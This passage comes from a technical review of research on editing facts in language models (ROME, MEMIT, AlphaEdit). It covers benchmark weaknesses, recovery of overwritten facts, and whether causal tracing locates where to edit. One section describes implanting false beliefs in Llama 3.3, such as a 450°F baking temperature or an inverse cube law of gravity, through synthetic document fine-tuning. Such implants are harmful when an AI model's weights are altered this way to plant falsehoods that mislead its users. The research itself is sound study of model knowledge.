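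The authors' explanation is that GPT stores the two directions separately. If so, a one-way edit may be no shallower than a fact that the training text states in only one direction. But training text often states a well-known fact both ways, and editing only one direction leaves the model giving conflicting answers. This counts against the claim that the edit changes the model's knowledge, because the authors require knowledge to hold across contexts.

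Edited models also invent related facts. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he invented the first vaccine and worked with the physician Joseph Lister. They warned that such guesses are plausible but have no basis in evidence. Still, the example shows that the edit affected sentences quite unlike the edit prompt. False facts are also hard to use as tests, because there is no correct answer to what Curie would have discovered as a doctor, so no benchmark can score most of these continuations as right or wrong.

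Other tests found failures of specificity that CounterFact had missed. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, GPT-2 completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". In 2023, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues modified CounterFact to test for this by putting text from the edit in front of the prompts about neighbouring subjects, and specificity fell sharply. The original prompts never mention the edited subject, so they mainly measure side effects when nothing has triggered the edit. The benchmark therefore missed a fault in the edits and gave ROME too favourable a score, 75.4.

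Also in 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues used a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether edited models also update the facts that follow from an edit. If an edit gives someone a new parent, the model should also name new siblings. They found that editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, didn't change related facts consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Guo and colleagues briefly describe two further benchmarks. MQuAKE uses questions that require several steps of reasoning, and QAEdit shows that edits can succeed less often when a model answers natural questions in free text than when it is given the edit prompt. Failures on RippleEdits and MQuAKE are direct evidence against the claim that editing changes what a model knows, since a model that knows a fact should be able to reason from it.

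### How deeply does a model believe the new fact?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also tests practical use and resistance to argument. It defines belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The facts ranged from plausible news items to claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

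The study tested AlphaEdit, MEMIT's successor, but not ROME or MEMIT. It compared AlphaEdit with persuasive system prompts and with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on 40,000 generated documents that support the false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A separate model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers then tested the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false, instructing it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and having another model argue against the false fact over four turns.

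AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Models trained on synthetic documents used the false facts in indirect tasks and mostly defended them, except for the most implausible ones. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal states, usually classified the implanted claims in these models as true and the original facts as false. Belief could still vary with the task. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when criticizing a text.

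AlphaEdit may have failed partly because of how the test was set up. Each false fact was a description several paragraphs long, which Slocum and colleagues split into single-sentence edits. Many of these sentences probably concerned the same subject, which editors of this kind handle poorly. The study therefore doesn't show how well a model absorbs a single ROME edit. It does show that changing a model's weights can produce something much closer to knowledge than AlphaEdit achieved, though this took about 20 million tokens of training text for each fact.

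In one of their additional experiments, the researchers kept the number of documents fixed and compared training on paraphrases of a single description with training on varied documents. Variety made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect tasks. A model can thus answer direct questions well without having integrated the fact. CounterFact's paraphrases are reworded versions of one direct prompt, so this result is evidence against using its generalization score as a measure of knowledge, for any editing method.

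### Does the old fact survive?

Researchers have also tried to recover a model's original answers after an edit. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used only the edited model, with no record of the edit or of the original matrix. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, to the original weights. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by the size of $\sigma_i$:

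$$\hat{W} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). Removing that piece restored the model's original next token for 87% of 310 edits, and removing the 11 largest restored it for about 94%. The best restoration rates were 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and about 63% for Qwen2.5. On newer models, the edit was spread over several pieces and was harder to remove.

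Youssef and colleagues could also read the new object from the edited weights. They trained the rest of the edited layer to produce the object from five meaningless input tokens, swapping in a different edited matrix for each example. On edits held out of training, accuracy ranged from 91% on Qwen2.5 to 99% on GPT-2 XL. They attribute this mainly to the excessive probability an edit gives to its new object.

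These results show that an edited fact leaves a conspicuous trace, but not that the old fact survives while the edit is in place. Subtracting ROME's update from the edited matrix restores the original matrix exactly, so subtracting an approximation of the update should restore much of the original behaviour.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that the old fact survives editing in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They trained a mask that sets the same entries in the edited matrix to zero for every edit. They trained it on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations. For ROME, the mask removed between 10% and 15% of the matrix, and the old object became more probable than the new one in 82% of the unseen edits on GPT-2 XL, 79% on Llama 3.2 and 68% on Qwen2.5. The corresponding figures for MEMIT were 74%, 78% and 70%. Without the mask, the old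 object was more probable in at most 7.2% of cases.

Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each module contributed to the prediction. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the new object as it normally did to the original one. Later attention modules picked up this strong signal, while later MLP modules behaved much as they did for the original fact. The mask removed the extra attention. They conclude from this that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them.

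The ROME and MEMIT authors' account of recall would predict that some of the original fact survives an edit. If several middle layers each add information about a subject, rewriting one of them leaves the others' contributions in place. The mask results are therefore compatible with that account, but they count against describing an edit as the replacement of a fact. Holmov and colleagues also found that ROME's success fell from 98% to 38% when the mask was active during editing. This is weaker support for their explanation, because disabling part of the matrix that ROME writes to could hinder an edit for many reasons.

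Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered edited models' original answers without changing any weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 vectors that goes in front of a prompt, then tested it on 1,000 others. With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 80% of cases across three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3) and five editing methods, which included MEMIT but not ROME. A prefix made of ordinary text tokens, which anyone can type into a prompt once it has been found, achieved 49%.

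A prefix could recover a fact by weakening the edit. For a key $k$, the edited matrix returns $Wk + \Delta k$, where $\Delta$ is the change made by the edit. Like any text before a name, a prefix changes $k$ and therefore $\Delta k$. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the size of $\Delta k$, summed over the edited layers, by 64% to 87%. But Baser and colleagues found similar reductions for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit isn't the whole explanation.

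The 80% figure also overstates how many old facts survive. It counts a recovery whenever the model returns to its previous top prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. In the same study, the unedited GPT-2 XL answered correctly for only 21.7% of the facts, GPT-J for 33.0% and Llama 3 for 52.8%, so many recoveries probably restored a wrong or empty continuation. For example, GPT-2 XL originally continued "The Evaporators was created in the country of" with "the same name", and Youssef and colleagues' reversal brought those words back. Holmov and colleagues' main measure avoids this problem by comparing the old object with the new one, but it shares CounterFact's weakness of comparing only two probabilities. A cleaner test would count only facts that the model answered correctly before the edit.

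The prefix also raised unedited models' average recall from 35.8% to 55.1%, so part of its effect is unrelated to undoing edits. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't prove that the old knowledge remains intact in any particular internal state. But the same 16 vectors are used with every prompt and can hardly contain the answers for hundreds of unseen subjects. When the model returns to a correct answer, most of the information must still be in its edited weights.

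## Does finding where a fact is recalled tell you where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the MLP layer that ROME edits. To check the choice, they ran ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best with the key from the last subject token. At that token, generalization and specificity were highest in the middle layers, and generalization peaked at layer 18. With keys from other tokens, the edits generalized poorly, spread to other subjects, or both. The authors took the match between the tracing and editing results as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

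The match is between two averages, though. Tracing effects and editing success could both be highest in the middle layers on average, but in different layers for a particular fact. If tracing shows where the model keeps a fact, an edit should work better at a layer where that fact's trace is strong than where it is weak. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

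### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The researchers used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded each layer's largest effect at any token as a share of the total effect.

ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9 (3 to 8 counting from zero, as the MEMIT paper does). For many facts, the effect was strongest elsewhere, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The exact positions are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the window of layers restored. A ten-layer window centred on layer 1 can restore only layers 1 to 5, which makes layer 5 look stronger than the layers just below it. With narrower windows, the peaks move toward the first and last layers.

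Hase and colleagues then used ROME to edit each fact at layer 6, its default in GPT-J, and at eight other layers from 1 to 28. Their measure of efficacy was the increase in the new object's probability, as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. In a regression across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised the figure to 94.8%.

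The result held on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, with ten-layer windows, and with tracing effects from the last subject token only. It also held when the researchers located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them after noise. In a separate analysis of 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should be most informative, tracing still added only 0.2 points. The researchers didn't try replacing the subject in the prompt with another real one, which Zhang and Nanda prefer to adding noise.

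### Was there anything left to predict?

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation in success for any measurement to predict.

The 94.7% is also less informative than it seems. Because the other layers scored so similarly, nearly all the variation between layers must come from layer 28, the last in GPT-J. ROME changes the MLP output at the last subject token, and no attention module follows layer 28 to carry that output to the end of the prompt. An edit at layer 28 therefore can't change the prediction unless the prompt ends with the subject, wherever the model stores the fact.

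Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores that leave more room for variation. The table gives the percentage of variance explained for ROME edits to GPT-J. Its overall score is the plain average of the other three.

| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Generalization (paraphrases) | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Specificity (neighbouring subjects) | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
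| Overall | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

Generalization is the fairest test because the choice of layer left more than 70% of the variance unexplained, yet tracing accounted for only 2.4 percentage points of it. That gain is statistically significant, but with several thousand edits even a small gain easily can be. It also doesn't show that stronger traces go with better edits, since a negative relationship improves a regression's fit as much as a positive one. For the overall score, the relationship was somewhat negative at most layers.

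The near-perfect success rate explains why the efficacy result is so extreme, but tracing is still not a good guide to editing individual facts. Hase and colleagues also conclude that the choice of layer matters far more than tracing, but in the specificity figures, neither mattered much for side effects on similar subjects.

Which layer is best to edit also depends on what counts as damage. To test whether the subject keeps its other properties, the researchers had the unedited GPT-J continue prompts of the form "Space Needle is a", then measured how well the edited model predicted those continuations. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this test than editing earlier ones, the reverse of the pattern for the other scores. Including this score in the average reduced the differences between layers and moved the best choice slightly toward the middle of the network.

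### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Tracing restores the true answer after noise is added to the subject, whereas ROME leaves the subject clean and installs a false answer. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks to narrow this difference. In their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the true answer is Spain, and the usual edit would change it to Sweden.

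They tried each task with four methods: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column gives the largest gain in explained efficacy, among the four methods, from considering tracing results as well as the choice of layer.

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual edit | Clean | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 |
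| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Produce the model's answer for the noisy subject | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" likely | 3.2 |

Only Fact Forcing showed a noticeable link, and only with fine-tuning. Tracing added 2.7 points when the researchers fine-tuned one layer and 3.2 when they fine-tuned five, but less than one point with ROME or MEMIT. In the other tasks, neither the target answer nor the direction of the change had made much difference, so Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input. That fits Zhang and Nanda's concern that traces made with noise partly reflect how the model responds to noise. Fact Forcing has no practical use, and even in that task an early-to-middle layer was a better choice than the layer identified by tracing.

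The failure on Fact Erasure is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help with deleting it. But an edit can also make "Spain" unlikely by adding a signal that outweighs the stored fact, without changing the weights that store it. So success at that task needn't depend on finding the fact either.

### Storing a fact and overriding it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. This is plausible because ROME's search for a value vector doesn't require the old fact to be in the edited layer.

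They summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any one of the middle layers could store any given fact. If the middle layers are interchangeable, editing the one that holds the old fact should work no better than editing another. The conjecture therefore predicts the lack of correlation within the middle layers, but not ROME's high efficacy at layers 1 and 25.

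Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Sumu Zhao and colleagues for the finding that exchanging layers changes a transformer's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the damage that arbitrary swaps cause, and so find it puzzling that edits succeed at so many layers. The two readings are compatible if neighbouring layers can be swapped but distant ones can't. In that case the conjecture would cover only a limited band of layers.

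The conjecture also weakens the authors' own argument that successful edits show where facts are stored. If a new fact could be inserted at any middle layer, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that the old fact was there.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions: where a model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, and where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. They still credit the tracing results with revealing the role of early-to-middle MLP outputs at the last subject token. They also accept that ROME works better at that token than at others, but note that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence than the averages in the original check. The advantage could also arise because the key at that token identifies the subject by its full name and doesn't depend on the words that follow, so an edit there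 should generalize well regardless of where the old fact was stored.

Meng and colleagues can therefore still describe recall by its token, type of module and broad region of layers, but they can no longer claim that successful editing independently confirms the layer. Hase and colleagues advise ignoring a fact's trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer, which is roughly where tracing had located recall on average. For GPT-J, tracing helped to find a good default layer for the whole model, but it doesn't improve on that default for a particular fact.

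### How the authors narrowed their claims

Meng and colleagues had softened their language before this criticism appeared. Their early 2022 preprint, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, proposed a "localized knowledge hypothesis". Its abstract distinguished neurons for "knowing" a fact from neurons for "saying" a word. The version published at NeurIPS later that year replaced "Knowledge" in the title with "Associations". This claims less, since a model can associate "Space Needle" with "Seattle" without being able to reason from that association. The new word fits the evidence on one-way edits better, but it doesn't address Hase and colleagues' objection to the claims about location, which the published paper kept.

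Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions of their study. Later papers from the same circle cite the result without disputing it. One is by Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, whose authors include Meng, Belinkov and Bau. They cite it alongside Geva and colleagues' work as evidence that the retrieval of a specific fact is complex and involves many layers and attention heads. Their own study asks how a model gets from the subject's hidden state to the answer, and whether a simple formula can approximate that step:

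$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state at the last subject token and $o$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. For each relation, the researchers calculated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples, using the derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$. The constant $\beta$ corrects for the formula's tendency to underestimate changes. The researchers tested 47 relations on GPT-J, and in 48% of them the formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. They suggest that a relation with so many possible answers may need a more complicated computation over several layers.

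Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the formula to find the change in $s$ that should turn one answer into another, such as "trumpet" into "guitar" for Miles Davis. Across relations, the success of these changes correlated strongly (0.84) with how well the formula matched the model. An account of the mechanism therefore predicted where an intervention would work, a link that Hase and colleagues had failed to find for tracing. But the correlation was this strong only when the researchers chose the layer and other settings to make the interventions succeed, and it was much weaker when they chose them to make the formula match the model best.

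Hernandez and colleagues used the same formula to show that the subject's hidden state can hold a fact that the model doesn't output. They gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking for the answer again. The model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time, but the formula recovered it in 54% of cases. This supports the 2022 account of what the last subject token contains, without relying on a weight edit.

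The CEO result has held up in later work, but it may be weak evidence about where the model stores the fact. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread on the newer OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capital cities to 7.5% for a person's father. They then built a separate readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", which shows what a subject's hidden state prepares the model to output. Across 28 relations, the linear formula tended to do better when this readout ranked the correct answers higher, with a correlation of 0.74. CEOs were among the exceptions, and the formula did 26 points worse on them than the readout predicted. Rohweder and colleagues attribute such cases to the hundreds of possible answers, nearly all different. The formula can therefore fail even when the hidden state contains useful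 information about the answer.

### A test on a different architecture

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), also from Bau's lab, studies Mamba, a recurrent language model with neither attention nor MLP modules. In each block, one pathway carries information between tokens and another, the gate, controls how much passes through. An output matrix then processes the combined result. The researchers corrupted prompts by swapping subjects, as Zhang and Nanda had recommended, and traced 400 facts in a version with 2.8 billion parameters. As in GPT, states at the last subject token had strong effects in the early-to-middle layers.

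Sen Sharma and colleagues then applied ROME at every layer, to the input matrices of the two pathways and to the output matrix, using 2,000 CounterFact edits. A further reason for these experiments, they note in a footnote, was Hase and colleagues' finding that the locations tracing identifies aren't necessarily the best ones to edit. Edits to each of the three matrices scored well over a range of early-to-middle layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues say this matches what Hase and colleagues had observed in transformers.

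Location still mattered for edits to the gate and output matrices, which generalized less well after about layer 43, close to the point where states at the last subject token stopped affecting the answer. Tracing therefore gave a rough idea of how late a layer could be edited and the edit still generalize. It was less helpful for choosing which matrix to edit. Edits to the gate failed abruptly at some middle layers, even though it looked like the natural counterpart of GPT's MLP modules because its effects were concentrated at the last subject token. Editing the output matrix gave the best results. The researchers point out that its output had stronger effects at the last subject token than the gate did, so the traces could have justified either choice, and editing experiments were needed to decide between them.

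Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that recall is localized because the models process text from beginning to end, so they can first identify the subject at the end of its name. This would explain why such different architectures behave alike. The later results on diffusion language models complicate the idea, because those models process text in both directions and still recall facts mainly at the subject's tokens.

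### What Bau and Belinkov have since endorsed

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, including Bau and Belinkov, survey the internal units that researchers use to explain a model's behaviour. *Computational Linguistics* published the survey in March 2026. The units include single neurons, attention heads, the full output of a layer or MLP module, and directions that combine many neurons. Mueller and colleagues argue that each has advantages and drawbacks, and that the right choice depends on the aim of the study. They also call for new kinds of unit and for standard evaluations. The 2022 work treated an MLP layer as the place where a fact is stored, but on this view the layer is only one possible unit of analysis.

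*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the computations inside neural networks, is more direct. Bau is one of its 29 authors. The review describes ROME as initial progress toward editing based on an understanding of the network. It then cites Hase and colleagues, and a 2022 critique by Thibodeau, as evidence that the field has "not yet found appropriate model components to intervene on". Elsewhere it describes individual layers as too coarse a unit for dividing a network into its working parts, and warns that the mechanisms behind different pieces of knowledge may overlap. Bau therefore co-wrote a review that treats ROME's choice of component as inadequate, although a review with so many authors can't show how Bau would weigh each point.

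Sharkey and colleagues still expect a better understanding of networks to make more precise edits possible. Hase and colleagues likewise think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point. Bau still taught tracing in the 2026 lecture as a way to explain a model's output, a use that doesn't require tracing to pick the best layer for an edit.
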